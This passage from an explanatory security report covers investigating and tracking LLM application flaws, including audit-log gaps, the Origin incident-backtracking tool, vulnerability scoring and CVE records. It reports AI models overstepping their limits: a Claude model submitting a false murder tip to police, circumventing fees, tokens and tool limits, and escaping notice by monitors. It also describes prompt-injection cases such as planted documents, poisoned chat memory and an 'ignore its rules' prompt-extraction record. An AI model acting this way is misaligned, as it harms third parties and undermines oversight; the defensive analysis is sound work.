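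Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not issue a CVE. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When he objected, it cited the rating. Korman accepts that this reason fits Microsoft's written policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

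The automatic fix protected customers from then on without a software update, but they still had to work out which of their older logs to distrust. A hospital that uses the audit log to show who opened patients' files would need to know that records from before 18 August 2025 may be incomplete, as would an employer who had used the log to clear a departing employee of copying documents.

### Administrative changes missing from Copilot Studio's log

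Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports a similar failure in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles, a researcher at Datadog, was studying how attackers could abuse the tool for phishing when some expected events failed to appear. She then created a test agent, made a series of changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of change had left no record:

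- changes to whether users must log in to the agent
- changes to the settings that record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other people in the organisation
- publishing a new version

The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. During that time, someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to the public and switched off its conversation records, and the security team would have had no audit log entry for either change. Anonymous conversations would not have appeared in the audit log either, because the log covers only logged-in users.

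Microsoft repaired the logging by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. In November, the same test showed that the first two were missing again. Both were still unreliable when Knowles published her account in March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

A SIEM rule cannot compensate for such a gap. The shop could write a rule that raises an alert whenever someone removes an agent's login requirement, but if the event never arrived, the rule would raise no alert, just as if nobody had made a change. Korman and Knowles both found the gaps by performing an action and checking whether the log recorded it. A security team can schedule the same check, and should repeat it regularly, since Datadog's successful test in October would have been misleading by November.

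For the affected weeks, Knowles suggests searching related logs, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio and records of agents that users created or deleted. These can show who was using the tool, but not what they changed.

### Prompt text and privacy

The Microsoft 365 audit log records who used Copilot, when, and which files were involved, but by design it omits the text of the prompt and the answer. Microsoft stores that text separately, and compliance staff need different tools and permissions to search it.

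Keeping prompt text separate from the audit log protects employees' privacy. An organisation may copy its audit log into a SIEM that dozens of analysts, including outside contractors, can search. Employees' prompts may contain a colleague's diagnosis, a draft dismissal letter or a question about their own pregnancy. If the audit log included the prompts, those analysts could read all of this, and so could anyone who broke into the SIEM.

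But leaving out the text makes prompt injection harder to investigate, just as masking the shop's emails would. If Copilot opens 40 files for one employee in a minute, the log looks the same whether she asked for a comparison of 40 contracts or one document contained hidden instructions to collect the others.

Agentforce divides this information differently between Salesforce and the customer. Its audit trail stores prompts and answers in the customer's own account, according to Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, but sending events to a SIEM requires a paid add-on. Salesforce's team therefore sees unusual behaviour but not the prompts and answers involved. Customers have that text, but without the add-on they get no timely warning of unusual behaviour.

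A company that runs its own agents can put the metadata in the SIEM and the full text in a separate store, which staff may open only for a particular incident and with a second person's approval. In deciding how long to keep the text, it has to weigh data protection law, which favours a short period, against the need for a long one when investigating a slow attack.

### From 1,895 possible entry points to one

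Privacy is also one reason why investigators' logs contain so little detail. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives two others: detailed logging slows a program down, and developers do not foresee which function calls will matter. The paper's tool, Origin, fills in some of the missing detail by combining the log with the program's source code.

The main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that searches the web and a collection of documents and then writes a report. A user complains that one report, on whether Nvidia's stock price was rising, contains false information, although other reports were correct. The analyst considers whether the model made something up, someone tampered with a web page, or someone planted a false document in the collection.

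The log contains the question, the research plan, the web page addresses and the requests to the model. These entries rule out the first two explanations, but the log does not record which function read from the document collection. Static analysis finds 1,895 function calls in the source code that could bring in outside content.

The log can shorten that list a little. One line begins "Starting research for", and the analyst can find the statement that prints it and the functions that lead to that statement. Calls on program paths that cannot reach those functions played no part in the incident, and removing them leaves 1,518 calls.

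The analyst would have to read the code around each remaining call to see whether it involves stored documents, which would take almost 13 hours at 30 seconds per call. The names of the calls are little help. For example, `loader.load()`, the call that let in the false document, could just as well load a web page.

Origin sorts the program's functions by the kind of information they handle. A developer first labels the functions that exchange data with an outside source, such as the web or the model, or an inside one, such as stored documents or the agent's memory. In GPT-Researcher, 41 of 607 functions needed a label. Fixed rules then spread these labels along the paths that data takes through the code and sort the functions on those paths, apart from helpers such as error handlers, into four groups:

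- Functions that receive input, such as a user's question
- Functions that plan and act, such as calling the model or fetching a web page
- Functions that recall stored information
- Functions that assemble prompts

The analyst can now search by group. For the false report, the query is `CHECK (PK DEPENDS_ON RR) AND (PA DEPENDS_ON PK)`, where RR stands for recalling, PK for assembling prompts and PA for planning and acting. It finds code in which stored information flows into a prompt, and the prompt into an action. For each half of the query, Origin follows data forward from the source group and backward from the group that depends on it, and keeps what both searches reach. In GPT-Researcher, this leaves 2,213 of 7,284 variables.

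The analyst uses the function names in the result to pick the variable where stored text enters and the variable where the false report comes out. A second query returns four paths between them. One path matches the run in the log and starts at `loader.load()`.

Origin identifies the line of code that let the false document in, but not the document. GPT-Researcher's log did not record which file the program passed to that line, so the user has to search the collection, which may hold hundreds of files, to find the document and delete it. The investigation ends with advice to the developers to log the file name just before that call.

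### Origin's results and limits

Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight incidents in five open-source programs. In each, an analyst using Origin identified a single entry point, which was correct. The last column shows how much of the program's data-flow graph remained after the search by group. The three Quivr attacks planted something and later exploited it, so each needed two such searches.

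| Program | Entry point | Share of the graph left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher (research reports) | Web search result | 36% |
| GPT-Researcher | Stored document | 30% |
| Quivr (chat assistant) | Chat message saved in memory | 8% and 6% |
| Quivr | Uploaded file | 16% and 11% |
| Quivr | Web page saved to the document store | 19% and 6% |
| aider (coding) | Code file | 34% |
| MetaGPT (software development) | Specification file that another agent wrote | 20% |
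| SWE-agent (software development) | GitHub issue | 10% |

The first Quivr attack shows why an investigator may have to look at events before the harmful conversation. An attacker sends a chat message with false information about Nvidia's stock price, and Quivr saves it in its database. When a user later asks about the stock, Quivr retrieves the message and repeats the false information. The first pair of queries traces the wrong answer back to the chat history, and the second pair traces the chat history back to the function that receives messages. The shared database table connects the two.

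Existing code analysers did much worse, even when given the correct entry point and the place where the harm occurred. Cai and colleagues tested only whether Joern, CodeQL and Pysa could connect the two. Joern and CodeQL failed on all eight incidents. Pysa succeeded on one, under a looser standard that required it to identify only one function on the correct path. The tools lost track of the data in several places, for example when a program wrote it to a database and read it back later.

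Origin's perfect score on the eight incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were not a fresh test. The researchers had added one of its nine sorting rules after their own case studies exposed a gap. They tested the labelling step with four outside participants but did not report a trial in which outside investigators used the tool to solve incidents. Origin also depends on a correct first reading of the log. An analyst who had wrongly blamed a web page for the false Nvidia report would have searched the wrong group of functions.

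Origin sorts functions with precision and recall between 70% and 88%. The errors mattered less than they might have because the analyst reviews the results and chooses where to search next.

Origin's most important limit is that it covers only programs with a fixed workflow, such as the seven-line version of the support assistant. If the model chooses the tools, the code alone does not show which tool brought in the attacker's text. Origin did handle SWE-agent, whose model chooses its tools, but there the entry point and the harm both lay outside the part where the model makes its choices. Origin also loses the path when a framework such as LangChain passes a call to a tool. For agents that choose their own tools, an investigator would need a method like AgentTracer, which works from the agent's log and written reasoning.

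### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Origin and AgentTracer both start after someone has noticed a problem. On 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed actions by Anthropic's models that had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. The models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted forms on real websites, worked around tokens and fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit in one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

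The police case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On the evening of 18 July, the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the tip form and said that it had seen someone matching the description nearby. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

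Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considers the impact of all the cases minimal. In this case, the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police found the tip, which they already had in their records, after Anthropic called them. The sender had left the name and contact fields blank, and the entry looked like any other worthless tip. Only Anthropic's transcript showed that a model had written it and why, so nobody else could have discovered the cause. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have had no transcript to find.

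This failure was one of review, unlike the Copilot case, where records were missing. Anthropic had automated monitors, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, and others that search transcripts for such escapes. The police form would not have matched the patterns these monitors look for, because the model had access to real web pages as part of its task.

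Checking the model's actions against its instructions might also have missed the tip. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A cruder rule that held every form submission to an outside website until a person approved it would have caught the tip.

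Reading more transcripts is not a simple remedy at Anthropic's scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a separate search for models that had reached the open internet. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 48,000 false alarms on that many transcripts.

Anthropic has added a validation step to future tests and switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the organisations affected by such incidents, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary, 2026). A company can do so only after it notices the incident, which took 72 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case.

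## Vulnerability platforms inside organisations

Vulnerability platforms help organisations record flaws, decide how urgent they are and get someone to fix them. They do this well when a flaw has a fixed location and a definite repair. A successful prompt injection has neither, which may help explain why many flaws in LLM applications stay open. Cobalt's customers resolved 38.4% of the high-risk flaws its testers found in LLM applications, compared with 77.3% of those in APIs, according to the penetration-testing firm's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

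### Three findings about one agent

Suppose the shop runs the version of its support assistant that chooses between `query_orders` and `send_reply`, and three checks each find a problem.

| Finding | Found by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code flaw | Code scanner | `query_orders` runs any SQL that the model writes |
| Over-broad permission | Check of cloud settings | The account `orders-db` can read every table, including customers' addresses |
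| Prompt injection | Hired tester | In 1 of 20 attempts, an email made the agent send out 200 addresses |

All three contribute to the same leak. Two products show how a platform would handle them. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud offers AI posture management, which inventories models, agents and their settings and checks them for risky configuration. DefectDojo is an open-source platform that collects findings from many scanners. The details below come from the vendors' documentation, which covers what the products are meant to do but not how well they do it.

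### Discovery and the AI bill of materials

The first step is to find the agent, which Microsoft calls arguably the main role of AI posture management. Staff enable the posture management plan for their cloud accounts, then use a search tool to list the models and AI workloads in them. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* lists Azure and Amazon's cloud as supported, and a separate Microsoft post adds Google's Vertex AI.

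The support agent should appear in the list if it uses a model in one of those accounts. If it runs on a server in the shop's back office and calls a model provider directly, a search of cloud accounts would probably miss it. The shop would then have to look for those calls in its code or network records.

The next step is to list the agent's parts in an AI bill of materials (AI BOM). An ordinary software bill of materials lists packages. Microsoft's AI BOM also covers data and AI artefacts, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* mentions third-party models, training data and adapters, which are small add-ons that change how a model behaves. For the support agent, the list might look like this:

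| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Packages | Agent framework and LiteLLM, with versions |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 12 |
| Tools | `query_orders` (runs SQL as `orders-db`), `send_reply` (sends email) |
| Data | Orders database, help pages |

The row on tools matters most for security because it shows what a hijacked agent could do. OWASP says that lacking a central list of tools, with their permissions and usage policies, is one of the risks that lead to tool misuse.

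An inventory also needs to record versions. The MCP server postmark-mcp went through fifteen clean versions before someone added a line that sent users' data out, according to Help Net Security. An inventory that listed only the server's name could not show which agents ran the bad version. Inventories also go out of date quickly. Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, seven release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A company that uses such projects would need to regenerate its inventory automatically with each update.

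OWASP (2026) offers an open-source generator for AI BOMs. In its maturity model for organisations that use agents, OWASP expects an AI BOM only from the third of four levels (Infosecurity Magazine, *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, 2026). A company can therefore use agents, have generic AI policies and run occasional attack tests without having a list of the agents' components.

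### Importing the findings

Many code scanners can write their results in SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), a common format that lets one importer read reports from different scanners. The report on the shop's code flaw might look like this (simplified):

```
{"ruleId": "model-output-to-sql",
 "level": "error",
 "message": {"text": "Database runs SQL written by the model"},
 "locations": [{"file": "assistant.py", "startLine": 4}],
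 "partialFingerprints": {"lineHash": "39fa2ee980eb"}}
```

The fingerprint is a short code that the scanner calculates, for example from the text of the flagged line, so that a platform can recognise the flaw after it moves within the file.

DefectDojo converts the scanner's severity rating into its own. For CodeQL reports, it uses the score CodeQL attaches to each security query, and 9.0 or above becomes Critical. According to DefectDojo, queries without a score get a rating based on their level, so an "error" becomes High and a "warning" Medium. These ratings describe the type of flaw, so the shop's SQL flaw would get the same rating whether `orders-db` could read one table or all of them.

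The posture check produces the permission finding and locates it by account and setting. Defender can also place it on an attack path, a chain of weaknesses that an attacker could follow to sensitive data. The tester's finding has no file, line or setting, so the tester has to describe it and attach the email and the trace.

The platform can also include alerts from the running application. Microsoft says Defender monitors AI applications for unusual activity and attaches supporting evidence to its alerts. If an alert shows that a real email made the agent read 200 addresses, all three findings should move to the top of the list.

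### Merging duplicates

The shop scans its code every night, so the scanner reports the same flaw again every morning. DefectDojo's *About Deduplication* lists four ways to recognise a repeated finding. The platform can compare scanner identifiers, compare hashes (short codes computed from chosen fields), try the identifier first and then the hash, or use an older method that only the open-source version still has.

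For CodeQL reports, DefectDojo's default hash uses the file, the line number and the scanner's identifier for the flaw. If a developer adds a one-line comment above a flaw on line 4, the flaw moves to line 5 and its hash changes, so it may look new. For SARIF imports, DefectDojo can match on the fingerprints instead, but an administrator has to change the settings.

Repeated reports of the permission problem are much easier to match than prompt injections, because the account and the setting keep their names. Two testers who trick the agent into leaking addresses will have written different emails, so a platform that compares the emails records each success as a separate finding. If it compares only the title "prompt injection", it merges an attack by email with one through a help page, although the two may need different repairs. A better matching key would combine the agent, the way the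 text got in, the tool it triggered and the harm.

The platform should link the three findings rather than merge them. They describe one attack but require separate work, and a merged record could close when only one part was done.

### Scoring with CVSS

Organisations usually rank vulnerabilities by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data the attacker could read, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or above is Critical.

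Assessors disagree about the severity of even ordinary flaws. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) notes that the NVD gave one flaw a score of 8.8, while the security company Snyk gave it 5.5. In an example from *Narratives Mislead* (2026), answering a single question differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to change the severity level.

Prompt injection is also difficult to assess because the damage depends on what the agent can do. An email that makes the support agent leak addresses would do no harm if sent to an agent that can only look up opening hours. The attack worked once in 20 attempts, so the assessor also has to decide whether to rate it as easy or difficult.

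*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average CVSS scores in the Low band for flaws in agent skills, with 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure. A language model acting as a judge still rated the skills with data exposure as suspicious, because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out. This disagreement does not show that the judge was right, since neither rating measures harm.

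### What OWASP's scoring adds

OWASP's system for agents, AIVSS, raises the CVSS score according to how much freedom the agent has. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft on 19 March 2026. The calculation has two steps:

*uplift* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *uplift*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, memory, ability to change identity, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself, and how hard its decisions are to trace. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection.

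In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal over many messages. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the assistant just gives inaccurate answers. The example's factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1, which is High. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory instead of focusing on a patch.

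That is useful advice, but the scores are less useful for deciding what to fix first. OWASP works through ten examples, and they all end up High or Critical:

| Band | By CVSS | By AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP also tells users to treat scores within one band as equal, which would leave seven of the ten tied for first place.

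The uplift cannot reorder findings that have the same factors. Suppose an assessor gives the shop's code flaw a CVSS score of 8.7 and the permission 5.3, and *F* is 5 for both. The AIVSS scores are then 9.3 and 7.6, so the order is the same and the gap is about half as wide. AIVSS can reorder findings about different agents, or about different abilities of the same agent, so it helps most when a company has many agents with different abilities.

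The result is also very sensitive to *M*. Strong protection sets *M* to 0.67, which reduces even a score of 10 to 6.7, so an assessor who accepts a team's claim of strong protection turns any Critical finding into a Medium one. OWASP requires evidence before assessors lower *M*. It calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust the figure as organisations report results.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with *F* instead of adding an uplift. One of its threats, an attack on a shopping agent before the user approves a payment, has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an *F* of 6.5. Version 0.5 gives it 7.2, lower than its CVSS score, while version 0.8 gives 9.4 with the same inputs. A platform should therefore store the version with each score.

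*Beyond the Mandate* also tested whether different people reach the same result. Eight raters from universities and industry answered the scoring questions for 25 selected threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) fell into the same band as the original rater's. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so true agreement could be only moderate. The raters also worked from written threats with the system's design already fixed. Company staff would first have to work out what the agent can do, which leaves more room to disagree.

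### Assigning the work and closing the record

The code flaw goes to the software team, and the permission problem goes to whoever runs the database. The prompt injection has no obvious owner, because the model provider trains the model, the software team writes the instructions, and the database staff control what a hijacked agent can read. OWASP proposes a specialist role for turning scores into enforced limits on an agent's tools, autonomy and memory. A small organisation could instead assign the finding to the team that owns the agent and give it authority to request changes from the others.

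The platform then has to confirm that the repair worked. When DefectDojo compares a new report with the previous one from the same tool, it treats any finding missing from the new report as resolved. This works for the code flaw because the scanner checks the same code in the same way every night. It also works for the permission, because the account either can read the customers table or cannot.

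A prompt injection can disappear from a report by chance, even if nobody has changed anything. The tester's email worked in 1 of 20 attempts. If its true success rate is 5%, another 20 attempts will all fail 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The tester would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence, and about 600 to rule out a rate of 0.5%. Even then, the test covers only that email, and an attacker can write another. Scanners that use language models to read code have the same problem if they report a flaw one night and miss it the next.

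No patch is certain to stop prompt injection, but an organisation can still close the finding if it asks what happens when the model obeys a malicious email, rather than whether the model will obey it. A tester can replace the model with a stand-in that always returns the attacker's chosen output and check what the program does with it. Because that output is fixed, the test gives the same result every time.

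The stand-in test shows that fixing the permission alone is not enough. If `orders-db` can read only the orders table, the attacker no longer gets addresses from the customers table but can still read other customers' orders. If `query_orders` instead accepts only an order number and the program itself adds the sender's address to the query, the attacker gets no one else's data. The team can then close the finding for this attack, even though the email may still fool the model.

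Some agents need broad access to do their jobs, and their owners may have to accept part of the risk. The record should then show who accepted it and when they will review it. OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a company adds models, tools or memory. The AI BOM can trigger this automatically, so that a change of model reopens the finding and repeats the test with the tester's emails.

### Cobalt's data on repairs

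The best figures on how companies deal with such findings come from Cobalt's penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of these tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's testers rated 32% of the findings in LLM applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. The 12% includes the LLM tests, although Cobalt calls it the rate for "all other vulnerabilities" in the subtitle of its announcement, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. The table compares the LLM results with those in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025).

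| Findings in LLM applications | 2025 report | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk findings resolved | 21% | 38% |
| Average time to fix, for those resolved | 19 days | 36 days |
| Prompt injection as a share of findings | 11.5% | 37.6% |

Despite the improvement, the resolution rate is the lowest of any type of test. Cobalt describes the ratio of unfixed to fixed flaws as "2-to-1", but 62 to 38 is closer to 1.6 to 1.

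The 2.7 ratio compares the shares of findings that are serious, so it does not mean that an LLM application has 2.7 times as many serious flaws. If a test of an ordinary website finds 25 flaws, three of them serious, the share is 12%. If a test of a chatbot finds six flaws, two of them serious, the share is 33%, although the chatbot has fewer serious flaws. The published summaries do not give the number of findings per test.

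The tests are also not a random sample, because Cobalt's customers pay for them and choose which applications to submit. These customers may take security more seriously than most companies, in which case the resolution rate elsewhere would be even lower. They may also submit the applications that worry them most, which would raise the share of high-risk findings. The data come from Cobalt's own platform, so a flaw that a customer fixed without updating the record may count as open. Cobalt began testing LLM applications only in 2022, so findings in them are probably newer on average, and customers have probably had less time to fix them.

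The longer repair time is hard to interpret. Cobalt argues that customers fixed the easy flaws first and have now moved on to harder ones. That fits the higher resolution rate, but slower work on the same kinds of flaw would also lengthen the average. Cobalt calls the figure a mean in its 2025 report and a median in its 2026 article, so the two may not be comparable. Both figures leave out unfixed flaws. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) uses a better measure for its overall results, the half-life, which is the number of days it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open in the count. Only 38% of high-risk findings in LLM applications have been resolved, so they may not have reached a half-life yet.

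Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low resolution rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix. This can explain only part of the low rate. If Cobalt's severity figure for 2026 means that testers rated 34.4% of prompt injections as high-risk, prompt injection accounted for about 40% of all high-risk findings (0.376 × 0.344 / 0.32). Since 62% of high-risk findings remained open, at least a fifth of them were open flaws of other kinds, provided that both figures cover the same tests. In the 2025 report, the most common finding in LLM applications was SQL injection (19.4%), which a customer's own developers can repair.

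### Whether a central platform speeds repair

Cyentia's analysis suggests that organisations differ mainly in what they do after a test. The fastest and slowest start with about the same share of high-risk findings, but the fastest tenth take 10 days to fix half of their findings and the slowest tenth take 249. Organisations that test continuously as part of a programme fix 45% of their critical findings within three days, while those that test mainly for compliance fix 10%.

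These comparisons concern how organisations run their testing, so they do not show that a central platform speeds repair. Organisations with a continuous testing programme may also have more staff, better software or managers who care more about security, and neither Cobalt nor Cyentia separates the effect of a platform from these differences. Cobalt sells such programmes. The vendors' documentation covers features rather than results.

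In Cobalt's survey, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, but only 15% of security staff agreed. A shared platform that stores the deadline and date of each repair would let both groups check whether deadlines are met, provided staff do not mark prompt injections as fixed whenever a retest fails to reproduce them.

A company with many teams could measure a platform's effect by introducing it to teams in random order and comparing the half-life of high-risk findings between teams that already have it and teams still waiting. It would count repeat attacks as well as closed records, because otherwise a team could appear to improve by closing its prompt injection findings too early.

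## AI flaws in public vulnerability records

By mid-November 2026, only 29 public records carried the flaw type created for prompt injection, although more than 100,000 new flaws in software of all kinds had been recorded that year. The public system works well for a flaw in an AI package that has a name, a version number and a repaired release, but badly for models and assistants that a vendor hosts, because customers often cannot see which version they are using and the vendor may fix a flaw without publishing anything. This affects a company's own vulnerability platform, which relies on public records to learn of flaws in other people's software.

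### How a flaw gets a record

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the agent framework that the online shop uses and reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign CVE numbers. Many CNAs are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CNA responsible for the product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether the flaw qualifies and, if so, has another CNA number it.

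A CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, state its type and link to a public source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD, which usually receives the record within an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. NIST analysts then "enrich" the record by assigning a CWE type, adding a CVSS score if there is none, and writing a CPE statement, which lets software identify the affected products and versions.

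The shop's platform can then compare the records with its AI BOM. If the shop runs an affected version of LiteLLM, the platform opens a finding, copies the type and severity from the record, and lists the fixed version as the remedy. This works only if the record has the product name and versions in a form the platform can match.

The flaw on line 5 of the support assistant would probably never get a CVE number, because CNAs should not assign one to a product that was never publicly available. People outside the shop can email the assistant but cannot install it. The same applies to most LLM applications that companies build for their own use, so their flaws are recorded only in internal platforms.

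### Types created for LLM software

MITRE added two CWE types for LLM software in 2024. CWE-1426 covers programs that do not sufficiently check what a generative model returns. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers programs that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. The support assistant has both weaknesses. It joins the email to the instructions on line 3 (CWE-1427) and runs the model's answer on line 5 (CWE-1426).

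MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 for real flaws. It recommends CWE-94 (code injection) when a program runs a model's output as code, and CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injections. It allows CWE-1427 but warns that indirect injection may need a different type if the real mistake was trusting a third party's text. An analyst could therefore reasonably file the support assistant's flaw under CWE-89, CWE-77 or CWE-1427, and a search for any one of them would miss records filed under the others.

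The counts reflect this advice. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three records with CWE-1426, one of them for GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. For CWE-1427, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 records in early August 2026. A page of the same name from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 in mid-November.

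Most flaws in LLM software are classified under types that predate LLMs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analyses 295 GitHub security advisories for LLM-related packages. The advisories cover 99 flaw types, most often code injection (24 advisories), then command injection and unsafe deserialisation (22 each). Deserialisation rebuilds a program's objects from stored data and can run code that an attacker has hidden in that data. The study found no weakness specific to LLM software.

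That finding is partly circular. The people who label advisories choose from an existing list, and MITRE steers them towards its older entries, so a new kind of weakness could be common without showing up in the counts. MITRE considers the matter open. Its *CWE-1448*, published in April 2026, selects 17 weakness types for AI products, of which only four are specific to AI, and its notes describe how hard it is to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them. SQL injection is not among the 17, although it is the flaw on line 5 and the most common finding in Cobalt's 2025 tests of LLM applications.

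MITRE's advice on repairing CWE-1427 is uneven. In one example, a program puts two CWE numbers from a user into a prompt, and MITRE's repair rejects any input that isn't formatted as a CWE number, much like the order-number check in the support assistant. In another, the system prompt contains a secret token, and MITRE adds an instruction not to reveal it, which it says significantly reduces the risk. Such instructions did not stop AgentFuzz. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which is much safer.

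### Flaws that fit the system

Flaws in AI frameworks and tools usually have what a record needs. The table shows five.

| Record | Component | Flaw | Type | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch, a library for building and running models | A model file can run code even when loaded with the setting meant to prevent it | CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain's core package | LangChain can mistake outside data for one of its own saved objects | CWE-502 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
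| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote, which connects agents to remote MCP servers | A malicious server can run commands on the user's machine | CWE-78, operating system command injection | 0.1.16 |
| CVE-2026-18733 | Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | Prompt injection gets past the step at which a person approves a shell command | CWE-1427 | 0.8.0 |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix | Untrusted text reaches the prompt | CWE-1427 and CWE-349, mixing untrusted with trusted data | 2.53.0 |

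In the LangChain flaw, an attacker could reach an ordinary weakness through a model. LangChain marks its saved objects with a special key, but its save function failed to escape that key when it appeared in outside data. The attacker could use prompt injection to put the key into a model's output. When the program later loaded the saved output, LangChain could treat it as a trusted object and, in some set-ups, reveal passwords held in environment variables.

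The Strands flaw is a prompt injection that Amazon can fix definitively, because the approval step is ordinary code. A company can close the finding by installing version 0.8.0.

A version match shows where to check for a flaw, but it does not prove that an application is exposed. The PyTorch flaw matters to a company that loads model files from strangers, but not to the shop if its assistant only calls a model provider over the internet.

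There are still few public vulnerability records for MCP software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24, though its dataset may be incomplete. MCP-FSD alone confirmed 150 cases of tools that reach beyond their scope, so many flaws in MCP servers probably have no record.

### Flaws that fit badly

Under the CVE Program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may not assign or refuse a CVE number solely because of the type of technology, such as AI or cloud computing. In doubtful cases, a CNA should assign a number. The program also has a tag for products that run only as hosted services.

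Weaknesses in how a model behaves are still hard to record. NVIDIA argues that the flaw usually lies in the application or service around the model. For example, when an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, the model is working normally, and the weakness is that the service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. According to CVE Board minutes, the AI working group held a similar view and was drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers.

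One of the rules supports this view. When several products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions, each gets its own number if those functions can be used securely. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. The version of the support assistant that takes only an order number shows that a program can use an unreliable model safely, so the flaw belongs to the program. The argument is weaker for an assistant whose job is to read private email and act on it, because there may be no equally safe design for it.

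A hosted model may also have no version number that its customers can check. The rules allow a record to identify a product by date, so a CNA could publish that a service was vulnerable until 18 August. A platform that compares version numbers could not match such a record. Downloadable models are easier to check because they come as files, so a company can compare the fingerprint of its copy with that of a tampered one.

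Some prompt injections succeed only sometimes, but a CVE record has no standard field for the success rate or the model tested. CIRCL's page includes a record for REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant reveals its hidden instructions when a user tells it to ignore its rules. The record lists the affected versions but not the model. If REMS lets customers choose the model, one customer may be exposed while another running the same version is not. MITRE advises testing the same attack several times and retesting whenever the model changes, but a company has to keep the results in its own platform.

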